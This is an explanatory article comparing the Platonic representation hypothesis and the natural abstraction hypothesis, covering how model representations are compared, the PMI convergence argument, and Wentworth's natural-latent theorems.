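# The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Compared

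## Representations, concepts and the question at issue

The Platonic representation hypothesis (PRH) and the natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH) both concern whether different minds come to describe the world alike. The PRH comes from machine learning. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives and kind of input (such as text or images) differ. The NAH comes from AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that the world has low-dimensional summaries (ones that need only a few numbers) that match human concepts and that many kinds of mind will learn.

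Both hypotheses bear on the practical question of whether similarity between AI models is evidence that they use concepts people can understand. Suppose researchers find that two models organise their inputs alike, so that photographs that count as similar for one model also count as similar for the other. This finding alone cannot settle the question, because no human took part in the comparison. It could still be a clue, because if everything that learns about the world ends up with the same concepts, people should have them too. The strength of that inference depends heavily on what "organise alike" means, which researchers have defined fairly precisely.

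### How researchers compare two models

Each layer of a neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called the layer's activations. Huh and colleagues call the function f that produces such a list a representation. It assigns to each input x a vector f(x), which is a list of n numbers. These lists are hard to compare directly between models. Their lengths may differ, and even when they match, the seventh number in one model need not correspond to the seventh in the other.

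So researchers compare relations instead. From a representation they compute a kernel, the table of similarities between every pair of inputs. Huh and colleagues fill in the table with inner products, K(x_i, x_j) = ⟨f(x_i), f(x_j)⟩, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose that two models each represent three photographs with two numbers:

| Photograph | Model A | Model B |
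|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Wolf | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Car | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

Each photograph has different coordinates in the two models, but the similarities between photographs are the same. In both models, the similarity is 0.8 for dog and wolf (for model A, 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6), −0.6 for dog and car, and 0 for wolf and car. The kernels are identical because model B's vectors are model A's rotated by a quarter turn.

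Comparing kernels removes differences that don't matter, but it also discards other information. *Reality and Practice* criticizes the PRH on the grounds that the method is purely relational, meaning it captures only how inputs relate to one another. In the example, both tables place the dog near the wolf, but neither records why. The reason could be fur, four legs, or snow in the background of both photographs.

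Kernel alignment is any score of how closely two kernels agree. A vision model and a language model have no inputs in common, so Huh and colleagues compared them using photographs from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model gets the photograph and the language model gets the caption, so the two kernels cover the same list of items.

They relied on the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Suppose k, the number of neighbours compared, is 2. If model A's nearest neighbours of image 1 are images 2 and 3, and model B's are images 3 and 5, the lists share one image out of two, so the overlap is ½. The score is the average overlap across all images. If the set has five images and the other four overlaps are 1, ½, 0 and ½, the score is ½. The measure ignores the order of the neighbours, so a score of 1 means only that both models pick the same ones for every image.

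A score of one half is no better than chance in a set this small. Each image has only four possible neighbours, so two models that each picked two of them at random would overlap by one half on average. The chance level falls quickly as the set grows. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 photograph-caption pairs and ten neighbours, for which random picking gives about 0.01. Their vision and language models reached 0.16, which is well above chance but far below 1. The researchers left open whether this score indicates strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

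The size of the set matters for another reason. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can share a nearest neighbour in a sparse set simply because nothing closer is available. If the set contains only one other photograph of a car, it will be the nearest neighbour for both models. If thousands of cars are added, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make. The models would then disagree, although neither match is wrong.

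Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures global similarity instead, comparing two kernels over all pairs of inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues tried it first and saw only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbours partly because CKA is so strict. They suggest it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That choice is reasonable, but it means that a claim that two models are aligned is incomplete without the name of the score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) orders the criteria by strictness and puts neighbour overlap near the bottom, well below the full agreement that the PRH predicts.

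### From similarities to concepts

The NAH is a claim about concepts, and a table of similarities alone is not a concept. Formal versions of the NAH take their terms from probability theory.

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. Most of what people think about is latent in this sense. For example, the eyes register light, and the brain infers a tree. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses the example of a die with an unknown bias, which has to be inferred from the rolls.

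The die also illustrates conditional independence. For someone who doesn't know the bias, each roll is evidence about the next, since a run of sixes suggests that the die is loaded. Once that person knows the exact bias, the chance of another six is the same whatever came before. The rolls are then independent conditional on the bias. The bias accounts for all the dependence between the rolls, and accounting for such dependence is much of what one wants from a concept.

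Entropy measures uncertainty, usually in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, the toss of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits, and a certain outcome has zero. For comparing concepts, the useful quantity is the entropy that remains in one thing once another is known. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a picture of a bike cut into small patches. Insofar as any single patch shows the bike's colour, the entropy of the colour given that patch is close to zero, so the patch nearly determines the colour.

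Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it with different latent variables. They credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising the underlying difficulty, that matching predictions do not guarantee matching internals. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's variables determine hers, whichever ones he uses. In terms of entropy, this means that little uncertainty about her variable remains for someone who knows his. She can be sure if her variable is what they call a natural latent. The mutual nearest-neighbour score does not test for this. A middling score does not show whether one could recover a particular variable in one model, such as whether an animal is a dog, from the variables in another.

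### Why alignment researchers care

People state their aims using concepts. "Don't harm anyone", for example, refers to persons and harm rather than to patterns of pixels. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values depend on the latent variables in people's own models of the world. People want others to be happy, not merely to look happy, and a smile can look much the same either way. An AI system's model may contain no variable that matches the human concept of happiness.

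In one of his examples, a system tries to learn what people want by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when they notice mass graves in the pictures. If a massacre happens in an obscure country and no picture shows it, they don't notice it and so don't object. The system may learn how people react to pictures without learning that they object to the killings themselves, and conclude that people prefer killings to stay out of the news.

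Different concepts also make a system hard to inspect. Researchers have a few standard tools for finding or changing what goes on inside a model:

- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train, on labelled examples, to predict from a model's activations whether some concept is present.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time.
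- A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations in order to induce some behaviour.

All of these are easier to use if the model's concepts resemble the researcher's. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, notes that a probe can find only a concept that somebody has already defined well enough to label. The probe may also detect activations that merely correlate with the concept and play no part in the model's output. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but the review reports that, more often than not, no small set of dictionary entries encodes the concept a researcher wants. The dictionary may be too small, its training data may be too narrow, or the model may not divide up the subject the way people do.

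*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers the worst case, in which human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI system's ontology, the set of things and concepts it uses to model the world. The system then could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words mean, and interpretability would find at best some weak correlations that break down in new situations. The essay attributes roughly this expectation to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, who had described AI thought as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". The essay itself gives that view a weight of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

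Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than the line quoted against him. He wrote that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more divergence from human concepts in concepts about action, and much more in those that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". On that view, an AI could share the human concepts that physics needs but lack the ones people care about most.

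### What convergence could support

Supposing that models do converge, there are at least three conclusions one might draw, and they need different evidence.

The most ambitious claim is that the models share human concepts. AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* draws from the NAH the hope that a very powerful AI would think in concepts humans can understand. Comparing models only with each other cannot establish this. Sharkey and colleagues describe image models that recognise elephants by their hide more than by their shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Two models that had both learned to look for fingers would agree closely about which photographs belong together, but neither would have the concept of a fish. Testing for human concepts therefore requires comparing the models with human judgements.

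Alternatively, convergence might mean that interpretability tools carry over, so that a probe or steering vector made for one model works on another. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the PRH and the NAH as forms of one idea, that neural systems develop universal concepts at sufficient scale, and infers that unshared concepts should become less of a problem for interpretability as models grow. Tools could carry over even if the concepts were not human ones. For example, a steering vector might have the same effect in a second model even if nobody can name that effect. But even perfect kernel alignment doesn't guarantee that a tool works unchanged on another model. In the example with three photographs, the kernels are identical, but a probe that labels anything with a first coordinate above 0.9 as a dog finds the dog in model A and nothing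 in model B. To use the probe on model B, somebody first has to work out the quarter turn between the two models.

Models may also share only structure that helps them perform. Huh and colleagues found that language models which align better with a vision model also score higher on tests of common sense and mathematics, and they read this as support for the idea that models are approaching an accurate representation of reality. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that some ways of sorting inputs are useful for the tasks developers set and better models find more of them. Useful structure can be unfamiliar to people. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as combinations of waves. People would ordinarily just add and carry. Even if every network learned the same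 method, researchers would still have to work out what it was, as they did for this network.

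## The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues claim that models that perform well share structure that is useful because it describes the world. This is a bolder claim than saying that models share the structure simply because it is useful. If they are right, models should come to share it even across modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text). They argue for this in a position paper, using a survey of earlier work, new experiments and a short mathematical argument.

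The argument starts with a world, Z. A camera turns part of it into an image, X, and a writer turns the same part into a text, Y. A vision model is trained only on images and a language model only on text, but the patterns in both kinds of data come from Z. A model that captures those patterns well therefore contains information about Z, and the more data and tasks it has to handle, the more of Z it has to capture. As two such models improve, their representations should become more similar, even if neither has received the other's kind of input. If they do, the similarity between the words "apple" and "orange" in the language model should roughly match the similarity between pictures of the two fruits in the vision model.

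The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only through the shadows it casts on a wall. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, explained the agreement between vision and language models in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026): "Because they're both shadows of the same world." Huh and colleagues also compare their idea to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that science converges on the truth.

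### From similar models to a model of reality

The hypothesis builds on an older, weaker idea. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) described two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks that perform equally well have incompatible internal representations, even if they differ only in the random numbers they started from. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

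To test which scenario is closer to the truth, they joined the lower layers of one trained image classifier to the upper layers of another, with a simple trainable layer in between. If the hybrid still works, the upper layers can use the other network's representation. Joining networks that differed only in their random starting point raised the error by up to 3%. Joining a network trained with labels to one trained without them raised it by up to 5%. Hybrids with untrained lower layers did much worse, so the connecting layer does not alone explain the results.

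These results support the Anna Karenina scenario, but they don't explain why the networks are alike. Networks trained on the same photographs could agree because they have all learned the quirks of that collection. The PRH adds the claim that networks converge on the statistics of the world behind the data. This is why comparisons between images and text matter so much to the argument. As Quanta Magazine points out, agreement across different datasets is better evidence of a common world than agreement on one dataset, and agreement across different types of data is better still.

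### The experiments of 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. They measured competence on 19 varied image-classification tasks from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on each model's representations and counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among all 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using ten neighbours and 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a separate collection of scenes. Models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another.

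However, 60 of the 78 models were ResNets, an older type of image network, trained by contrastive learning (explained below). Many of these ResNets had learned from synthetic images, so some of the disagreement among weak models may come from differences in their training data rather than their weakness.

To compare vision and language models, the researchers used the 1,024 captioned Wikipedia photographs described earlier. Quanta Magazine reports that they tested five vision models and eleven language models. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). The vision models had learned in various ways, such as by sorting labelled images, filling in hidden patches, or matching images to captions. To test language skill, the researchers measured how well each language model predicted 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text.

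Alignment rose roughly linearly with this skill, and the better language models aligned most with the better vision models. CLIP, the vision model trained with captions, aligned best, as expected. Its alignment fell after further training on image classification alone.

Even the top score of 0.16 was a best case, because the researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest-scoring pair. Deeper models offer more pairs to choose from, which could by itself produce part of the upward trend. Koepke and colleagues later found that alignment drops substantially on sets of millions of items, but Brbić Lab, a research group at EPFL in Switzerland, found that neighbour overlap stays significant after correcting for model size. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the trend holds for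 newer language models if the captions are clean and informative.

Huh and colleagues found the link mentioned earlier between alignment and performance on other tasks by comparing language models with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose linearly with alignment. Scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, seemed to stay low up to some level of alignment and then climb. The GSM8K result looks less secure, since Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation when they repeated the comparison with different models and captions.

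### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards a shared representation. The first is the number of tasks, since each new task rules out some representations and leaves fewer that can serve them all. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it, and so more likely to converge on it. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend to find simple fits, and they suggest that this tendency strengthens with network size. The experiments above did not separately test these hypotheses about training.

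### A candidate for the endpoint

Huh and colleagues make the phrase "a statistical model of reality" precise for an idealised world of separate events that occur in sequence. Each event can be observed as a picture, a word or something else. Every kind of observation is one-to-one, so a given event always produces the same picture, and no other event produces that picture.

The derivation starts with co-occurrence. Choose a window of time, and let P(a, b) be the probability that two observations drawn from the same window are a and b. Let P(a) be the overall probability of a. If a and b had nothing to do with each other, they would occur together with probability P(a)P(b). Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the actual figure with this chance level:

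PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

It is positive when things occur together more often than chance predicts, zero when they do so exactly as often, and negative when they do so less often.

Next comes the learner. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell two sorts apart. Positive pairs come from the same window, and negative pairs consist of two observations drawn independently. Suppose that a share p of the pairs are positive. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds that the pair (a, b) is positive are

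pP(a, b) / [(1 − p)P(a)P(b)]

The logarithm of these odds is PMI(a, b) + ln[p/(1 − p)]. The second term, c, is the same for every pair.

The learner has to express its log-odds as the dot product of two vectors, one for each observation. If it learns the task perfectly, then

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c

The left-hand side is an entry in the learner's kernel, so the kernel is the PMI table with a constant added to every entry.

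The last step extends the argument to other modalities. Because observations correspond one-to-one with events, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two corresponding words. A learner trained on pictures and one trained on words therefore both learn the same PMI table, that of the events.

For example, suppose that four events are equally common, and that rain tends to occur with umbrellas and fire with smoke. Each event has a probability of 0.25, so if the events were independent, any pair would occur together with a probability of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

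| Pair | Actual probability | Ratio to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event with itself | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| Partners (rain and umbrella) | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| Non-partners (rain and fire) | 0.025 | 0.4 | −0.92 |

Suppose the learner gets five positive pairs for every four negative ones. The constant is ln(5/4), or 0.22, so the dot products should be 0.69 for partners and −0.69 for non-partners. A network can produce these dot products by representing each event with a single number, 0.83 for rain and umbrella and −0.83 for fire and smoke. Two of these numbers multiply to 0.69 if they have the same sign and to −0.69 if they have opposite signs.

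The table stays the same if words replace the pictures. "Rain" and "umbrella" still occur together with probability 0.10, and "rain" and "fire" with probability 0.025. A language network might represent "rain" and "umbrella" as −0.83 and the other two words as 0.83, but its dot products would be the same as the vision network's.

If there were equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, the constant would be zero and no vectors could produce the table. The sum of all 16 entries would be negative, but it has to equal the squared length of the four vectors added together, which can't be negative. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if the world is smooth enough, a condition they admit is somewhat strict. They add that convergence probably doesn't require an exact match.

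A wider gap between the proof and the experiments is that the proof is about contrastive learners, whereas the language models in the Wikipedia experiment learned by predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues cite other work suggesting that predictive models also learn co-occurrence, but their derivation doesn't cover such models. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) call the PMI argument idealised. They prove a related theorem for networks that learn to give similar vectors to paired views of the world. This theorem also assumes one-to-one observations, and it shows that the representations match up to a rotation.

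### The colour study

Colour can be used to test the idea on real data because researchers already have a good map of how people perceive it. In the colour space CIELAB, the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev et al., 2021) compared this space with the way language models represent 18 common English colour words. The models were trained only on text, but the similarities between their representations of these words partly matched the similarities people perceive. For BERT, the rank correlation was about 0.25 at the best layer, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. Larger models matched human perception better than smaller ones, and even pointwise mutual information (PMI), a simple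 statistic based on which words occur near each other, captured some of the structure.

Huh and colleagues repeated the language part with 20 colour words and added a version for images. They sampled 300,000 pixel colours from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and counted how often each pair of colours occurred within four pixels of each other. They treated each colour as a label, so similar pixel values could not influence the result. They then computed the PMI of each pair, treated a high PMI as a short distance, and looked for the three-dimensional arrangement that best fitted these distances.

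For language, the researchers put each colour word into three short sentences and took its representation from two text models, one trained contrastively and one trained to fill in missing words. The arrangements of colours from both text models and from the counts of neighbouring pixels all looked roughly like the one in CIELAB. This similarity is encouraging for the PMI account, but the evidence is a visual comparison of pictures that the researchers had rotated and scaled for the best fit. Colour is also an unusually easy case because three numbers describe it well, and it is harder to see which neighbouring pixels would reveal a concept like ownership.

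Two of the same researchers, Isola and Brian Cheung, later tried to draw out more of the sensory structure in text models. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) found that prompting a text-only model to "see" or "hear" brings its representations closer to those of vision or audio models.

### What Huh and colleagues do not claim

Huh and colleagues describe the PMI analysis as a starting point for a fuller theory. The PMI kernel is one candidate for what models converge on, and other assumptions could lead to a different one. The hypothesis could therefore still be true if this candidate were wrong, but it would then lack a precise statement of the endpoint.

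The proof also assumes that observations lose no information. Suppose that in the four-event world, rain and smoke both appear on camera as grey haze. Haze then has a probability of 0.5, and the probability of haze and umbrellas occurring together is 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125. This is the same as if they were independent (0.5 × 0.25), so their PMI is zero. A language model would still learn that rain goes with umbrellas, but a vision model would learn no connection between haze and umbrellas, even with more training.

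Real observations often lose information. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can fully convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and they ask how a picture could express a belief in freedom of speech. Alexei Efros, who works on computer vision, advised three of these four researchers and thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas most data have features that are hard to translate.

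To get around this, Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which alignment is limited by the information that two inputs share and by the capacity of the models. They tested part of it by having a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. The longer versions, which preserved more of what was in the image, gave higher alignment. This fits the weaker version, but that version predicts full convergence only for inputs that are rich enough.

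Huh and colleagues apply their argument to systems that have to perform well on many tasks, and they do not expect every system to converge. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do best with shortcuts that don't reflect the world in general. Even among systems built for many tasks, Huh and colleagues had not seen the same degree of convergence in every field. They mention robotics, where costly and slow hardware limits the amount of training data.

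AI researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Huh and colleagues also accept that this could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. In that case, some of the measured convergence would reflect researchers' preferences, and it would have been weaker if they had wanted something else.

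*Reality and Practice* questions how Platonic the endpoint is. It accepts the evidence of convergence but objects that a co-occurrence statistic doesn't amount to the reality behind appearances. Huh and colleagues allow a modest reading, in which an "event" is only a label that links observations and has no further physical meaning. The platonic reality would then be the pattern of co-occurrence itself.

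On either reading, human concepts play no part in the definition. Although Huh and colleagues cite research on similarities between networks and brains, and the colour study used human perception as its standard of comparison, the PRH would still be true if all capable models shared a kernel that matched nothing people have a word for. The four-event world provides a small example. Rain and umbrellas have identical rows in the PMI table, so a perfect learner has to give them the same vector. Every network trained in that world could learn exactly the same table, and none would distinguish rain from umbrellas.

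## The natural abstraction hypothesis

Unlike the PRH, the NAH includes the claim that the shared concepts are human ones. Wentworth's argument for this claim starts from physics rather than neural networks. He argues that very little information about one part of the world reaches parts far away, and that human concepts mostly describe the information that does.

### Information that travels far

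A gas can be modelled as a box of hard balls that bounce off each other without losing energy. Any measurement of the balls' positions and directions contains small errors, which the collisions magnify. In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview, Wentworth estimates that each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction. Thirty doublings multiply an error about a billionfold, so even very precise measurements soon become useless for predicting where a ball will be. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box never change, and predicting the gas much later requires only these three numbers. The ideal gas law relies on the same summary.

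Any predictor of the gas's behavior needs to know its energy, though a physicist and a neural network might write that energy down in very different ways.

Distance in space has a similar effect. Noise in a circuit's wires masks the motion of individual molecules in a resistor, so a capacitor elsewhere in the circuit responds only to the resistor's overall behaviour, described by V = IR. A gear affects the rest of a gearbox only through its angle, which is a single number. Six numbers specify the position and orientation of a solid water bottle, however many particles it contains.

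Wentworth defines "far away" using a series of nested boundaries around a system. Each boundary is a Markov blanket, meaning that the inside can affect the outside only through it. His telephone theorem describes the information that crosses all of them. The amount of information about the system can't increase from one boundary to the next or fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. After that, each boundary passes on the remaining information almost perfectly, so only information that travels without loss can reach arbitrarily far.

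The children's game of telephone shows how demanding this is, because even a small rate of error at each step destroys the message if the line is long enough. Suppose players pass a yes or no down a line, and each player gets it wrong 10% of the time. The tenth player has the original answer about 55% of the time, and the twentieth does barely better than a coin toss.

The direction in which information travels can also matter. Daniel Filan, the interviewer at AXRP, imagined a house with two antennas, one transmitting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that observers in the two beams would find different information relevant. In his view, the cartoon is a natural abstraction within its beam, just as a gear's speed is a natural abstraction within the gearbox. This reply is sensible, but it means that even in the most favorable version of the theory,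 the abstractions a mind needs depend partly on where it is.

The argument also applies to action, because an agent can change something far away only through the few quantities whose effects reach that far. Wentworth therefore expects agents, whatever their goals, to care about the same summaries that predictors use.

### Three claims and a thermometer

In 2021, Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims and proposed a kind of experiment for each.

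| Claim | Meaning | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | For most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system | Simulate something realistic in detail and measure how many numbers the far-away information takes up |
| Human-compatibility | These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language | Run the same kind of simulation and check whether people recognise the summaries |
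| Convergence | Many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries | Train predictors or agents in a simulated world with known abstractions, then look for those abstractions inside them |

The gas example supports abstractability but provides little evidence for the other two claims. For human-compatibility, Wentworth often cites how babies learn words. A baby can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. If an image consists of a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to divide them into apples and non-apples. A learner that started with no preference among these divisions would need something like 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies must therefore have a good idea of which things are likely to have names before they hear the names, and natural abstractions would explain how.

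This is good evidence that people share strong expectations about what counts as a thing, but weaker evidence that those expectations come from the world alone, because babies and the adults who teach them both have human brains. The claim is also more plausible for the things people care about, such as trees and other people, than for human values, and Wentworth is less certain about values.

Convergence needs a further argument, because good performance doesn't require recognisable concepts. Wentworth points out that a system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt the results only at the output, so that its internal activity looked like pure noise, and still behave perfectly. He expects real training to avoid such solutions because it favours strategies that still work when the data or the system's internal settings change a little. This is a conjecture about learning that the physics of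 gases and gears can't establish.

The experiments were difficult because calculating the far-away information directly requires averaging over all possible values of the noisy variables in between, which is infeasible for a realistic system. Wentworth planned to look for faster algorithms first. He would then train various learners in the simulated worlds, see which abstractions they learned, and prove theorems that explained the pattern. The eventual goal was an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form. To test the whole hypothesis, researchers would apply the tool to the real world and see whether people recognised the abstractions it found.

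### When one agent's variable determines another's

In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell set aside the question of what a mind will learn and look for variables that any adequate rival model must contain. Alice and Bob, the two agents with matching predictions, also agree on how to divide what they observe into two parts, X1 and X2. Each has a latent variable that accounts for all the dependence between the parts. Two conditions then matter for a latent variable Λ:

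- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so that P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part determines Λ on its own, so that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. It mediates between the parts of a system if, once it is known, one part provides no further information about another. The bias of a die mediates between its rolls in this way. A variable is redundant if different parts each reveal it, as patches of a bike's picture reveal the bike's colour. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, so either chunk reveals it. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one chunk provides no further information about the other.

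In an exact example, X1 = (c, d) and X2 = (c, e), where c, d and e are independent fair bits. The two parts share only c.

| Candidate | Does it mediate? | Is it redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| c | Yes: only d and e remain, and they are independent | Yes: both parts contain c |
| (c, d) | Yes | No: X2 does not reveal d |
| d | No: both parts still contain c | No: X2 does not reveal d |
| A constant | No: both parts still contain c | Yes: there is nothing to find out |

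Only c passes both tests. If Alice uses c, she can work it out from Bob's variable whether he uses (c, d), (c, e), or all three bits. If Alice used (c, d) instead, Bob might choose (c, e), and she could not recover d.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds in general. Their central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Their intuition for the proof is that any information shared by X1 and X2 has to pass through the mediator, and a redundant latent consists entirely of shared information. The exact case takes only a few steps:

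1. Fix a value of the mediator. X1 and X2 are now independent, and so is anything calculated from X1 of anything calculated from X2.
2. A redundant latent can be calculated from X1 or from X2, and both calculations always give the same answer.
3. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies.
4. For each value of the mediator, the redundant latent therefore has a single value, which means that the mediator determines it.

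Alice's natural latent is redundant and Bob's latent is a mediator, so his determines hers. If Bob's latent is also natural, hers determines his too, and the two latents contain the same information under different labels.

Their other main theorem is that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, since X1 trivially accounts for everything it shares with X2, or he could use X2. For Alice's latent to be recoverable from Bob's whatever he chooses, it must be recoverable from X1 alone and from X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. Her latent already satisfies mediation by assumption, so it must be natural.

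The theorems do not show that Alice or Bob will learn c as a separate concept. A mind that stores all three bits in one scrambled code still satisfies the conditions on Bob. But Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect convergence. The natural latent contains the least information of all the variables that mediate, so a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel saves capacity by using it. It also contains the most information of all the redundant variables, so a system that must cope with the loss of any single input benefits from tracking it.

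### Approximate natural latents

Exact natural latents are rare. Suppose X1 and X2 are fair bits that agree 90% of the time. A redundant latent must have the same value whether it is calculated from X1, as f1(X1), or from X2, as f2(X2). Since all four combinations of the two bits can occur, f1(0) must equal both f2(0) and f2(1), and so must f1(1). The latent is therefore a constant. But a constant can't explain why the bits usually agree, so no exact natural latent exists for them.

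An approximate latent can still come close. Suppose X1 and X2 are copies of a hidden fair bit, each wrong about 5.3% of the time, which gives the 90% agreement. The hidden bit mediates perfectly between them, but someone who sees only one copy still has about 0.30 bits of uncertainty about it, which is a lot for a one-bit variable. If each part contained three such copies instead of one, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.05 bits. Repetition makes a latent redundant, and everyday objects have a lot of it, as when a bike's colour shows in thousands of places.

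Wentworth and Lorell extend their theorems to cases like this by measuring each failure in bits. Let M be an approximate mediator and R an approximately redundant latent. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that X1 and X2 still share for someone who knows M. The redundancy error, ε_red, is a ceiling on the uncertainty about R for someone who sees only one of the parts. The uncertainty about R for someone who knows M is then at most

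H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

If both errors are small, M nearly determines R.

They work through an example with a biased coin. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second batch nearly determines it too, because the same side usually comes up more often in both. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, and tracking the two batches' errors separately cuts this to about 0.058.

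A rough calculation explains the number. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03. If the bias is within 0.03 of one half, either side could win, so Carol has about one bit of uncertainty. This happens about 6% of the time, so her average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

The error bound depends on how one groups the observations. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, treating each roll as a separate part gives a poor bound, because the guaranteed error grows with the number of parts. Splitting them into the first 500 and the last 500 should give a much better bound, since each half yields nearly the same estimate of the bias.

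The approximate version also connects natural latents to the box of gas. Suppose that after some time, one component of a system's state, such as the energy in an isolated box, has almost certainly stayed the same while chaos has scrambled the rest. That component can be determined from either the early or the late state, and given that component, the two states are nearly independent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect it to be an approximate natural latent between the two times.

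### Useful abstractions and unique ones

When Wentworth announced his project in 2021, a commenter, John Maxwell, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. Under the "useful" version, the number of good abstractions is limited, and an AI that learns enough of them will probably learn ours too. Under the "unique" version, there is one natural way to describe any phenomenon, and the AI will use the same one we do. Maxwell believed only the useful version. He took competing schools within a science as evidence against uniqueness, and noted that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. People might similarly lack abstractions that a future AI considers obvious.

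The distinction matters for alignment because, if only the useful version holds, developers still have to find the human concept among the many that a system has learned. Maxwell thought this was manageable, but they would need a way to check whether a given abstraction is the human one.

He also doubted that a summary has a natural size. A learner that knows the quantities in the ideal gas law can still improve its predictions slightly by tracking air currents in the box. Each extra number may help less than the last but still help a little. In that case, how many numbers a learner keeps depends partly on its capacity.

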